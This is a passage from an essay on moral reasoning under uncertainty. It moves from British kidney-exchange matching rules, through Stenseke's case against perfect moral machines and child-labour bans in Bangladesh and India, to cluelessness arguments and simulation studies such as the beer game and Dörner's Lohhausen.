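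maximise 2a + 2b + 2c, subject to a + b ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1.

Each 2 is the number of transplants in a swap. The first limit allows pair 2 to take part in only one swap, and the second does the same for pair 3. Adding the limits gives a + 2b + c ≤ 2, so a + b + c cannot be more than 2, and no plan can have more than four transplants. Setting a and c to 1 and b to 0 gives four, so we know this plan is the best without checking the others.

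For a larger pool, the computer finds such a ceiling by temporarily allowing fractions of an exchange, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer includes half an exchange, the computer splits the problem into one case where that exchange goes ahead and one where it does not. It then works out a ceiling for each case and discards any case that cannot beat the best plan found so far. In practice this can often rule out millions of combinations at once, though in the worst case it would rule out very few.

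Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 artificial pools modelled on the British one. The test took more than ten years of computing time, or roughly 25 minutes per attempt, including the slow methods. Britain looks for a plan only four times a year, so even a calculation that ran all night would not delay any operations.

The British pool is also fairly small. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) counts 281 patients registered in the year to March 2025. Over the preceding four years, the scheme led to 810 transplants, 292 in cycles and 518 in chains. About half the patients in the pool got a kidney through the scheme. In 2024/25, paired exchange provided 164 of the 874 kidneys that adults received from living donors.

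Only 71 per cent of the transplants the computer identified over those four years went ahead. Laboratories run further tests after the computer chooses a plan, and some patients or donors fall ill. The best plan on paper may therefore not lead to the most transplants.

### Five aims in a fixed order

Someone has to tell the computer what "best" means. The British rules, set out in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), give five aims in order of priority:

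1. Have as many "effective" two-transplant exchanges as possible. An exchange of three transplants counts if it contains an exchange of two that could serve as a fallback.
2. Have as many transplants as possible.
3. Have as few three-transplant exchanges as possible.
4. Have as many fallbacks as possible within the three-transplant exchanges.
5. Have the highest total match score.

Each aim matters only in choosing between plans that do equally well on all the aims above it. So officials don't need an exchange rate between, say, transplants and match points, whereas the Roskill team needed one for noise and travel time. The drawback of a fixed order is that no gain on a lower aim can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one.

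Surprisingly, the list puts the number of transplants second. Suppose pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way cycle, but no two of them could swap if the third dropped out. Pair 1 could instead swap with pair 4. The cycle gives three transplants and the swap gives two, but the British rules favour the swap. Spain's programme puts the number of transplants first, so it would choose the cycle.

The British order might still be right if three-way cycles fail often enough. Suppose each transplant has the same chance p of passing its final tests, independently of the others, and one failure stops the whole exchange. A two-way swap then leads to 2p² transplants on average and a three-way cycle to 3p³, so the cycle does better if p is above two-thirds. It probably is, since 71 per cent of planned transplants went ahead and some of the others must have failed only because of a problem elsewhere in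 the exchange.

On this rough model, the British order results in fewer transplants in such a case. Its defenders can point out that three-way cycles are harder to schedule and that a failed one disappoints three patients instead of two. Patients are also suspended from the list for kidneys from deceased donors until the first tests confirm the match. These are good reasons for caution, but officials had to decide how much weight to give caution before the computer could start calculating.

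The match score involves similar choices. Patients get 50 points for each previous quarterly run they took part in, and up to 50 more according to the share of donors their antibodies would attack. They get up to 15 points for a close tissue match and 3 if the donors are less than 20 years apart in age. A patient whose antibodies rule out practically every donor therefore gets the same bonus for that as for one extra run. Of the 96 patients in that position who registered between April 2021 and March 2025, three got a transplant through the scheme.

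### One hard-to-match patient or a chain of three

An altruistic donor's kidney can either start a chain of two or three transplants or go directly to one high-priority patient on the national waiting list. High-priority patients are very hard to match or have waited a long time.

In February 2024, officials updated how they score the difficulty of matching each patient. As a result, more altruistic donors began to match high-priority patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Offering of Non-Directed Altruistic Donors to Tier A Recipients*, a January 2026 paper.

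| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donors | 63 | 65 |
| Gave to a high-priority patient | 7 | 26 |
| Started a chain | 42 | 24 |
| Gave to the waiting list after finding no match in the exchange | 14 | 15 |
| Patients who got a kidney as a result | 129 | 105 |

There were two more donors in 2025 than in 2023, but 24 fewer patients benefited. However, the high-priority patients needed the kidneys more. Between 2020 and 2025, the typical high-priority recipient had antibodies against 93 per cent of donors, compared with 2 per cent for the typical first recipient in a chain. A patient who can accept almost any donor's kidney will probably get another chance, but one who can accept very few may not.

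Chains also change who on the waiting list benefits. Half of the altruistic donors who started chains had blood group O, which is the only group that patients with group O can normally accept. Only 6 per cent of the donors who ended chains by giving to the waiting list had group O. Chains produced extra transplants, but few of the kidneys that came back to the list could help its group O patients.

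A planner who wants the most transplants will start chains, while one who gives priority to people with the poorest prospects will often choose the single patient. The January paper gave an advisory group three options to vote on: keep the priority, end it, or apply it only to some runs. A computer could have carried out any of them. Since April 2026, high-priority patients have had first claim on altruistic donors before the January and July runs but not before those in April and October. The advisory group is due to review this compromise in February 2027.

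### Asking the public to break ties

Several plans often give the same number of transplants, so programmes need a way to choose between them. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried using the public's moral judgements to choose. They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not. Age came up most often as a fact that should count (80 mentions), followed by health-related behaviour such as drinking (53) and general health (44). The researchers had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

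They then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. They picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent.

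The researchers turned these choices into a score for each patient with the Bradley–Terry model, under which

probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores. The favourite scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the favourite about 81 per cent of the time. The scores reflect how many people preferred each patient, not how strongly. A score about four times as high therefore doesn't mean that people thought saving the favourite was four times as important.

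Nobody in the study had to choose between saving two people of one kind and three of another, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the plan with the highest total score from the plans that achieved that number.

They compared this program with one that ignored the scores, simulating five years of daily matching 20 times for each. Both programs matched about 62 per cent of patients overall. But with the scores, the most favoured type of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood group O or the donor had group AB. When the researchers kept the order of the scores but made the gaps between them tiny, the results hardly changed.

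A tie-breaking rule can therefore greatly affect someone's chance of a transplant without reducing the total number performed. A heavy drinker with blood group O could reasonably ask why strangers' views of drinking should count at all. Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these scores. They say a real programme should involve patients, donors and medical staff in setting the weights.

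### Stenseke's case against perfect moral machines

The salad bar example is part of Stenseke's broader argument about machines that follow moral theories. He asks how much work a computer would need to do to follow consequentialism (the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results), duty-based ethics or virtue ethics.

For consequentialism, he first imagines a machine that can instantly evaluate any outcome. Choosing the best of n single acts is then easy, because the work grows in proportion to n. If the machine can combine acts into plans, the number of plans grows as 2ⁿ, and faster still if the order of the acts matters. Four possible acts allow 15 plans, or 64 if order matters.

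A real machine also has to predict the outcomes. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating exact probabilities in a general network of causes is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. If the machine must plan for an unlimited future with only partial information, finding the best plan is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

Duties can be easier for a machine to apply, since it can check an act against a rule without comparing every possible future. Dana's promise to her friend would be simple to check, but a rule against causing harm requires the machine to work out what "harm" means and predict the act's effects. Stenseke also finds difficulties in very general rules, in situations where the right act depends on what others will do, and in the logic needed to reason about obligations.

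Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning, because the theory holds that people become virtuous through experience. A machine that learns this way may need an enormous number of examples, and it can learn the wrong lesson from a misleading set. Stenseke concludes from all these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

The argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns how the work grows in the worst cases, and doesn't show that a computer can't solve a particular case. Kidney programmes routinely find the best plan, although their problem is NP-hard in general. Undecidability is a more serious obstacle, but the proof that planning is undecidable assumes an unlimited future, which a quarterly matching run doesn't have. People face the same growing number of combinations and can check far fewer of them, so the argument gives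 no reason to prefer human judgement.

Stenseke accepts much of this, noting that small problems can be manageable even when the general problem is not, and that good approximations may exist when exact answers can't be computed. He concentrates on exact answers partly because the theories, read strictly, require the best act. A utilitarian who follows Bales can reply that the theory sets a standard of rightness and doesn't require anyone to calculate the best act every time.

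It is harder to answer his other reason, which is that anyone who settles for an approximation has to say how far below the maximum is acceptable. For cycles of up to three pairs, the best general guarantee that Barkel and colleagues report is roughly two-thirds of the maximum. If 90 transplants were possible, a method with that guarantee might find only 60, and nobody should accept the loss of 30 transplants to save computing time.

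Actual results can be much better than the guarantee. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints*, tested two fast methods on simulated kidney pools, and the resulting plans were very close to the best. Integer programming can also show how far a particular plan might fall short of the best one. If a computer has found a plan with 58 transplants and proved that no plan can have more than 60, stopping there forgoes at most two transplants. Officials can then decide whether to let it run another night.

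This reply works only where someone can calculate such a ceiling. No one could calculate one for London's third airport, because nobody had a complete list of the options or an agreed way to score them.

### Why this problem suits a computer

Almost everyone involved in kidney exchange shares the aim of arranging as many transplants as possible. A utilitarian will want this, and someone who puts duties first has little reason to object, because patients and donors join voluntarily and, in a cycle, donors give only if the patients they came to help receive a kidney. The two may still disagree about hard-to-match patients or heavy drinkers, but they can settle those questions before the computer runs the match without giving up the shared aim.

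The results are also easy to measure, because NHS Blood and Transplant can count how many planned transplants go ahead. Critics would have had less to argue about if the Roskill team had been able to check its price for noise against experience in the same way.

Finally, each run has a closed list of options. Pairs register by a deadline, compatibility tests show which exchanges are possible, and the computer has to consider only those. But officials close the list by setting the deadline, and their choice of date can reduce the number of transplants. Suppose pairs 2 and 3 from the earlier example register for the January run, and pairs 1 and 4 register for the April one. The best plan in January is to swap pairs 2 and 3, which leaves pairs 1 and 4 with no partners in April. Waiting until April would have allowed four transplants instead of two, but nobody could have known in January that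 pairs 1 and 4 would register. If they hadn't, waiting would have delayed the transplants for pairs 2 and 3 by three months with no benefit.

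## Banning child labour: when a rule moves the harm

A theory of duties seems to need far less information than the kidney programme's computer. Someone who thinks it wrong to employ children in factories only has to ask whether an act breaks that rule, without listing every combination of policies to find the best total. A ban on child labour is a good test of whether rules can avoid the problems of the airport and the health list, since almost everyone accepts some version of it.

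### The Harkin bill and the garment factories

In 1992 the US senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban imports of goods made by children under 15. It never became law, but it frightened the owners of Bangladesh's garment factories, which sold 60 per cent of their output to the United States. According to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997), they began to hide children from American buyers or lay them off. After Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993, they dismissed an estimated 50,000 children, mostly girls, whose employment was already illegal under Bangladeshi law.

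Shahidul News, the site of the Bangladeshi photographer Shahidul Alam, describes Saleha, an under-age worker who still had her job and had never heard of Harkin. Whenever foreign buyers visited, she hid under a table or in a locked toilet, or spent two or three hours on the roof in the sun.

UNICEF, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and local groups later traced some of the dismissed children to stone crushing, street hustling and prostitution, which UNICEF considers more hazardous and exploitative than making clothes. Several mothers had left their own jobs to look after children who no longer had work, so their families lost an adult's wage as well as a child's.

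The number of children dismissed is uncertain. Garment employers gave a figure of 50,000 in an October 1994 press release, and they had an interest in making the bill look harmful. UNICEF calls that figure an estimate and puts the number of children in the industry in 1992 at 50,000 to 75,000. A later survey of 1,821 factories found 10,500 children still at work. That fits a mass dismissal, although factory owners who hid children from buyers could also have hidden them from surveyors.

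The evidence about what happened to the children is weaker. UNICEF says that "some" were in worse work but does not say how many, and the children whom investigators could trace may not have been typical. The dismissals clearly pushed some children into greater danger, but the proportion could have been one in twenty or one in two.

### What the 1995 agreement added

In July 1995 the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO. The factories would remove all children under 14 within four months and hire no more. The children would go to school and receive a monthly stipend, and the factories would offer their jobs to qualified adults in their families. No owner was to dismiss a child until surveyors had counted the children and school places were ready for them. The manufacturers promised about $1 million.

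Like the bill, the agreement aimed to get children out of the factories, but it added schooling and an income, and it required the steps to happen in a set order. It was like the town council's best option, closing the coal plant and opening the bus line together.

The factories did largely stop using children. New Tactics, which collects human-rights methods, reports that monitors found child labour in about 42.5 per cent of factories in 1995 and 4.5 per cent in 2000. But the U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* says the monitoring project had withdrawn 27,923 children before it ended in 2004. That is more than twice as many as the first survey found, so either the survey missed many children or factories kept hiring them.

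It is less clear how many children the schools helped. UNICEF counted more than 4,000 pupils in 135 new classrooms by October 1996. Foreign Policy In Focus, an American think tank, later put the figure at roughly 10,000.

Khanam (2006), in *Child Labour in Bangladesh*, found that child labour had been increasing in Bangladesh while it declined in India and Pakistan. This national trend is weak evidence about the agreement's effects. A 1989 survey had counted 6.1 million working children in Bangladesh, 82 per cent of them in agriculture, so 50,000 garment workers were less than 1 per cent of the total. A ban on imports could not directly help children in farm or domestic work.

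### India's ban and the falling wage

Nobody knows what the Bangladeshi children would have done without the Harkin bill, but *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2015) comes closer to answering that kind of question for India. It examines a 1986 law that barred children under 14 from a list of jobs, including mining, rolling cigarettes and making matches. The law exempted family businesses and most farm work. An employer who broke it risked at least three months in prison or a fine of at least 10,000 rupees, but a false certificate of age cost about 100 rupees. Between 2002 and 2008, more than three million inspections led to only about 8,700 convictions.

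The economist Kaushik Basu had explained in 2005 how a weakly enforced ban could increase child labour. In his model, parents already work as much as they can and send children to work only to reach a minimum income. Then

number of children who must work = (income the family needs − adults' earnings) ÷ a child's wage.

Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day, the parents earn 80 and a child can earn 20. One child has to work. After the ban, an employer expects each child to cost him 10 rupees a day in fines and bribes, so he cuts the wage to 10. The family now has to send two children to work. Heavier fines make this worse until enforcement is so strict that nobody hires children. Then neither child works, but the family is 20 rupees short.

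Basu and Pham Hoang Van argued in *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998) that a ban can also raise adult wages, because employers who obey it have to compete for adult workers. If wages rise enough, parents no longer need a child's income. So the same rule can do good or harm, depending on how well the state enforces it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Basu's mechanism with national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94. They first compared children under 14 with those aged 14 to 17. Work became less common in both groups, but the chance of working fell by 2.6 percentage points less among the younger children. They treat this result as only suggestive, because they had just one survey from before the ban and the two groups might have been on different paths anyway. When they compared only 13- and 14-year-olds, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

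The main comparison is between children of the same age with different siblings. For example, one 12-year-old girl might have a 13-year-old brother and another a 15-year-old brother. The ban applies to the 13-year-old but not the 15-year-old, so the younger boy's wage falls and his sister may have to help make up the loss. Among children aged 10 to 13, having a sibling under 14 raised the chance of working by 0.9 percentage points after the ban, compared with having an older sibling. This increase was equal to 7.8 per cent of the rate before the ban.

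Other results fit the same explanation. Child wages fell relative to adult wages, and the increase in child work was concentrated in poorer families. The increase was also larger in states where the banned industries mattered more and inspections were more likely. The journal version, *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* (2020), again reports a relative rise in child employment.

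But the sibling comparison can't show the ban's total effect, because both 12-year-olds were too young for the listed jobs. If the ban kept some girls like them out of factories, it did so in both kinds of family, and the comparison would miss it. The 0.9-point estimate measures only the extra pressure from a sibling's lost wages. The 2.6-point estimate comes closer to the total, but its design is weaker.

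Not all bans backfire. Eric Edmonds and Maheshwor Shrestha found no jump in work at the legal minimum age across many countries, which suggests that such laws often have no effect. Caio Piza found that a ban in Brazil, enforced during childhood, later helped white workers in the labour market and harmed non-white ones.

### Where child labour fell

Hong Kong had nearly eliminated child labour by the 1990s. Inspectors made more than 250,000 visits to workplaces in 1986, and young workers had to carry identity cards with photographs. The government also guaranteed poor families a minimum income. UNICEF, which reports the case, adds that Hong Kong was almost entirely urban and had a thriving economy. These conditions make it hard to say how much the inspections achieved by themselves.

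Brazil's Federal District paid poor families a grant equal to the minimum wage if their children missed no more than two days of school a month. UNICEF says that far fewer children dropped out and that the scheme cost less than 1 per cent of the government's annual budget. But children can attend school and still work. Martin Ravallion and Quentin Wodon found this in Bangladesh, where a programme gave poor rural families grain for sending children to primary school. In *Does Child Labour Displace Schooling?* (2000), they estimated that child labour fell by about a quarter as much as enrolment rose for boys, and by an eighth as much for girls, so most of the new pupils' time in class came from something other than work.

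VoxEU's *Why do bans increase child labour*, by the economists who studied India, recommends discussing cash transfers and education spending as alternatives to bans. Unlike a weakly enforced ban, a grant raises the family's income, so under Basu's model the child would work less.

### What the duty leaves open

Suppose children have a right not to do factory work, and this right gives factory owners a duty not to employ them. An owner in 1993 could fulfil that duty in an afternoon by sending every child home. The duty leaves open whether he should also pay the children, give them notice or hire their relatives.

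An American importer who employs no children gets even less guidance. If she has a duty not to profit from child labour, she can meet it by buying from another country, but that does nothing for the children at the first factory. If she owes those children something, she may have to keep buying from it and insist on a school. Parents owe their children both food and an education, and some cannot provide both.

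International law puts much of the responsibility on governments. Article 32 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to set minimum ages for work and regulate its conditions, and Article 28 requires them to promote international cooperation to help poorer countries provide education. This help mattered at the time of the dismissals because UNICEF put Bangladesh's annual spending on basic education at $2 per person, compared with $130 in South Korea.

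In *Basic Rights* (1980), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that every basic right involves three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from being deprived by others, and to help them if they have been deprived. The factories fulfilled only the first duty when they dismissed the children. Fulfilling the other two usually requires several parties to act together. A girl whose family can't do without her wage, for example, needs both a school and a stipend for attending it.

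The answer also depends on whether rights limit what each person may do or set a goal for everyone, a distinction Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If rights are limits, or "side constraints", a factory owner must not employ a child even if she will go to work in a stone yard instead, because the wrong done there will be someone else's. If rights instead set a goal of having as few violations as possible, he should compare the factory with the stone yard and may have to keep her on.

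If the owner treats rights as a goal, he takes the indirect effects into account, but he then needs forecasts and some measure of how bad each violation is, much as the Roskill team did for its airport. He can avoid that calculation by treating rights as limits, but only because limits allow him to ignore the harm at the stone yard.

### "The duty stands"

A defender of the rule can reply that children went to the stone yards because nobody had provided schooling or replaced their income, not because the duty not to employ them was wrong. UNICEF takes a similar view. It holds that hazardous child labour must end without waiting for poverty to end, and that the world owes child workers "a meaningful alternative". It also points out that many parents of working children are unemployed or underemployed, and that employers prefer children because they are cheaper and easier to control. An owner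 who says that a family depends on its daughter's wage may have refused to hire her mother.

The reply explains well why the 1995 agreement was better than the dismissals. But the agreement also required owners to keep children at work until other arrangements were ready, and an absolute duty not to employ them would forbid that even for a day. The defender could sensibly say that the real duty is to end the children's employment responsibly. But the right date for ending it then depends on how quickly someone can open classrooms, so an owner can no longer apply the rule without considering its effects. Ross's theory handles the delay more easily, because he can weigh the duty not to injure the children against the duty to make up for having profited from them, though it doesn't provide a date either.

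The reply also gives an owner no guidance if nobody opens a school. He can rightly blame the government, the importers and Congress, but he still has to choose between employing a child illegally and sending her home to a family that needs the money. UNICEF concluded that anyone considering sanctions should first assess their likely effect on children and then keep monitoring it, so they would have to predict consequences as well as follow a rule.

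Rules still have one important advantage, which is that an inspector can enforce them by checking a child's age and job, without predicting anything about her future. Legislators do have to study the effects of different kinds of work first, when they decide what to prohibit, since UNICEF itself thinks some work is good for children.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

An assessment of the kind UNICEF wanted might look a few years ahead. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such an assessment covers only a tiny part of an act's effects. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, out of pity, spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler.

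Much less dramatic acts can have consequences on this scale. Anything that changes when a couple conceives will usually change which child they have, and that child will affect other people's lives and conceptions. A girl in Dhaka who loses her job may marry a different man, or the same man a year later. Centuries later, a large part of the world's population could be different people because she was dismissed. A utilitarian who has counted every child in the stone yards has therefore left out most of the consequences that the theory counts. Bales's distinction allows the theory to remain true as a standard of rightness, but Lenman objects that nobody could use it as a guide.

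The usual reply is to use expected value. Dismissing the girl might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might keeping her on. If there is no reason to think one more likely than the other, these possibilities cancel out:

difference in expected value = foreseeable difference + expected unforeseen difference,

where the last term is zero. The decision then depends on what people can foresee, however large the actual unforeseen effects turn out to be.

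Lenman had two objections to this reply. The first is that ignorance doesn't justify treating possibilities as equally likely, because the probabilities can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, responds in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a modest version of the principle is enough, because when the evidence on both sides is exactly parallel, it would be odd to be more confident of one outcome than the other.

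Lenman's second objection is that the reason left over is absurdly weak. He imagines commanders planning the D-Day landings who can't tell which of two plans will go better, but know that one will cause a dog to break its leg. If they really can't find out anything else, the dog's injury is a reason to choose the other plan, and nothing counts against it, though it seems a poor basis for choosing. The example is uncomfortable because real commanders should keep looking for better information.

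Greaves thinks that expected value deals well with these cases, which she calls simple cluelessness. It works less well in cases of complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions but don't know how to weigh them. The Harkin bill looks like such a case. The threat helped lead to an agreement that the ILO later adapted for Pakistan, East Asia, Africa and Central America, so it may have helped children far from Dhaka. It may also have taught factories to hide children, or persuaded poorer countries that campaigns for labour standards were really meant to keep out their exports. These possible effects don't come in equal and opposite pairs, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

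Invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that the foreseeable harm of the dismissals is −10. There is a probability p that the threat of sanctions speeds up the end of child labour elsewhere, worth +100, and a probability q that it delays it, worth −100. The expected value of making the threat is

−10 + 100(p − q).

If p and q are equal, the result is −10 and the threat is a mistake. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, the result is +10 and the threat is justified. The threat is justified only if p exceeds q by more than 0.1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether it does.

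Defenders of expected value say that a senator should make the best estimate he can, because doing nothing is also a choice with long-run effects. Critics answer that a precise figure would be arbitrary. An honest senator might say only that p − q lies somewhere between −0.2 and 0.3, so the value of the threat could be anywhere from −30 to +20. Expected value then doesn't rank the two options. Under Sen's rule he could treat both as permissible, but that would give him little help in deciding whether to introduce the bill. Greaves regards this as a real difficulty and doesn't claim to have solved it.

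None of this excuses failing to foresee what happened in Bangladesh within months, because anyone considering the bill could have asked families what they would do without a daughter's wage.

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that cluelessness can be a worse problem for a theory of duties than for utilitarianism, even though a theory of duties doesn't add up all future effects. Most such theories hold that the reason not to harm people is stronger than the reason to benefit them. But almost anything we do will, by affecting who is born and what happens to them, lead to serious harm for some people and great benefits for others. Suppose the expected harms and benefits are both 100. For a utilitarian they cancel out. If harms count double, the result is −200 + 100 = −100, and the safest course is to do as little as possible.

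A duty theorist can avoid this by saying that people aren't responsible for harms that come about through other people's choices. But that would also clear the factory owner, since someone else puts the girl to work crushing stones. To hold him responsible for the harm to her but not for his effect on distant generations, the theorist could limit the owner's duty to harms he could have discovered by asking. The owner would then have to find out where the children would go before he could know whether dismissing them was right.

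## Laboratory simulations: how well people track side effects

A factory owner who wants to know where dismissed children would go has to predict how their families, other employers and local schools will react over the following months. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how well people make predictions like this by putting them in charge of simulated firms, towns and regions. The researchers know how the whole simulated system works, so they can compare what people did with what would have worked better.

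### The beer game

MIT developed the beer distribution game to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. A case usually arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes costs $1 a week. Teammates try to keep their total cost low, but they may not talk to one another. Only the retailer sees how much customers order.

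Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, recorded 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable bookkeeping, which were played by 44 students and executives. Customer demand rose from four cases a week to eight in week 5, then stayed there. The factories' weekly orders peaked at 32 cases on average, four times what customers were buying. Players first ran short, by an average of 35 cases at the worst point, and then piled up an average of 40 cases they didn't need. The average team's costs were ten times Sterman's benchmark.

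The lowest possible cost was too hard to calculate, so Sterman took as his benchmark the cheapest version of a simple rule:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

Here a is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and b is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Costs are lowest when both are 1. A player whose b is 0 ignores each order until it arrives, and so keeps ordering more beer to cover the same shortfall. Sterman fitted the rule to the players' orders and found an average b of 0.34. Only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders into account.

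The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the players' failings, because Sterman chose the values that worked best for this pattern of demand, which the players could not have known in advance. But the players also wrongly blamed customers for swings that the players themselves had caused. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse.

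Knowing how likely each level of demand is doesn't solve the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) gave every player this information, and orders still varied more the further up the chain they went. Letting players see one another's stocks helped somewhat, mostly at the factory end. Practice also seems to help, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game.

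### Tanaland and Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave players dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary part of Africa, and the task of improving the inhabitants' lives. According to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a summary of Dörner's book of the same name, players could intervene at six points over ten simulated years, and famine struck around month 88. The players had improved food supplies and medical care, but the population then grew faster than the food.

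People who extend a trend in a straight line may not foresee such a famine until it is close. Suppose a region of 1,000 people can feed 1,500, and each year it can feed 80 more. The population grows by 7 per cent a year, which is 70 people in the first year. A planner who expects 70 more people every year will conclude that food will always stay ahead. But the yearly increase grows with the population, which overtakes the food supply in the fifteenth year.

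Lohhausen was a small town with its own watch factory, simulated with more than 2,000 linked variables. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a short account of the research, 48 people played the mayor for ten simulated years, and many of them ruined the town. In the lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) compared the best mayors with the worst and found that intelligence and education did not explain the difference.

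The worst mayors took up whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropped it as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. The best mayors worked out what they wanted and kept to it, while dealing with more problems at once. They also made other decisions to support each main one. For example, a mayor who wanted to end the housing shortage would arrange the finance as well as the building work. The town council needed the same habit to see that closing the coal plant required a bus line.

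Some players in Dörner's simulations turned against the people they were supposed to help. When production fell, one threatened workers with execution for sabotage. Another responded to a famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren.

Dörner's comparison doesn't prove that bad habits ruined the town, because a mayor whose town is failing has more emergencies to deal with. He also compared only the extremes, and the psychologist Funke describes the Lohhausen work as exploratory. But Bakken's *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure* (1989) found a related pattern in an investment game, where successful players talked about the future state of the system and unsuccessful ones were less likely to think about it.

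### When is the shop fullest?

Tanaland and Lohhausen were so complicated that anyone might have got lost. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave a much simpler problem to 173 graduate students, most with strong mathematical training. The students saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 per cent) and when the most left (95 per cent), but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest.

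The store is fullest in minute 13, just before the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Many students picked minute 8, when the store is filling fastest. They seem to have assumed that a total rises and falls with the flow into it. When the researchers asked 282 other students to draw how the number in the store changed, 54 per cent drew the right shape, and 71 per cent of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

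The same mistake can affect moral decisions. The liver waiting list grows whenever more people join than leave, even in a month when fewer join than before. Greenhouse gases accumulate in a similar way. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting them about twice as fast as natural processes removed them, so the amount in the air would keep rising until emissions had roughly halved. Yet experiments had found that most adults expected the amount to rise and fall with emissions. A voter who wants to protect future generations could therefore support a policy that only stops emissions from growing, wrongly expecting it to stop the gases from building up.

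The researchers tried several ways to improve people's answers to the store problem. Each pair of figures below gives the share of people who knew when the total was highest, then the share who knew when it was lowest.

| Change | With the change | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler graph covering 12 minutes | 52% and 41% | 44% and 31% |
| A bathtub or two cars instead of a store | 31% and 31% | 22% and 17% |
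| Permission to leave early once all answers were right | 16% and 13% | 19% and 22% |
| An easy practice question first | 27% and 38% | 8% and 16% |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though the practice question came close. Some of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so the experiments could have missed a real improvement. But when the researchers told 32 students which of their answers were wrong and let them try again, more than 80 per cent had each question right by the sixth attempt.

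A later experiment with 400 people, *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, found the same basic failure. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way researchers set the problem may hide what people understand. Format may well matter, but Cronin and colleagues had given some students the numbers in a table or in plain sentences, and those students did no better than students given a graph.

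### From ordering beer to moral choices

Ordering beer and counting shoppers are management tasks, so applying the results to moral choices requires two assumptions. The first is that the moral choice involves similar delays and feedback, which is true of the liver queue and the garment factories but hardly of Dana's Saturday morning. The second is that people don't become much better at forecasting when lives are at stake. The chance to leave early made no clear difference in the store problem, but it is a much weaker incentive than a child's safety.

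We also have to assume that officials with colleagues, computers and months to prepare face similar limits. Sterman didn't find it credible that real managers forget what they have on order, and he suspected that markets are unstable partly because each firm can't see what its competitors have ordered.

In one respect, the beer game is easier than a moral choice, because players shared a single objective, the lowest total cost, and knew exactly how the organisers would measure it. Their failures therefore did not come from incommensurable values or the choice of a moral theory. Someone who follows Ross would face the same difficulty in predicting effects, because weighing beneficence requires some idea of who will benefit.

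Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, had argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should take such limits into account. Economists usually assumed that people know all their options and choose the best. Simon replaced this assumption with "bounded rationality", the idea that people choose as sensibly as their information, time and mental capacity allow. They often "satisfice", or search until they find an option that is good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he gives the example of someone selling a house who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that exceeds it, without waiting for the best possible one.

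Satisficing shortens the search for options, but people still have to foresee what their choice will do. A council looking for any plan better than doing nothing would still reject the plant closure and the bus line if it considered them separately. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act can be right if its results are good enough, even if they aren't the best. Most utilitarians still judge acts by whether they have the best results, and treat satisficing as one way to decide what to do.

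### A standard without a calculation

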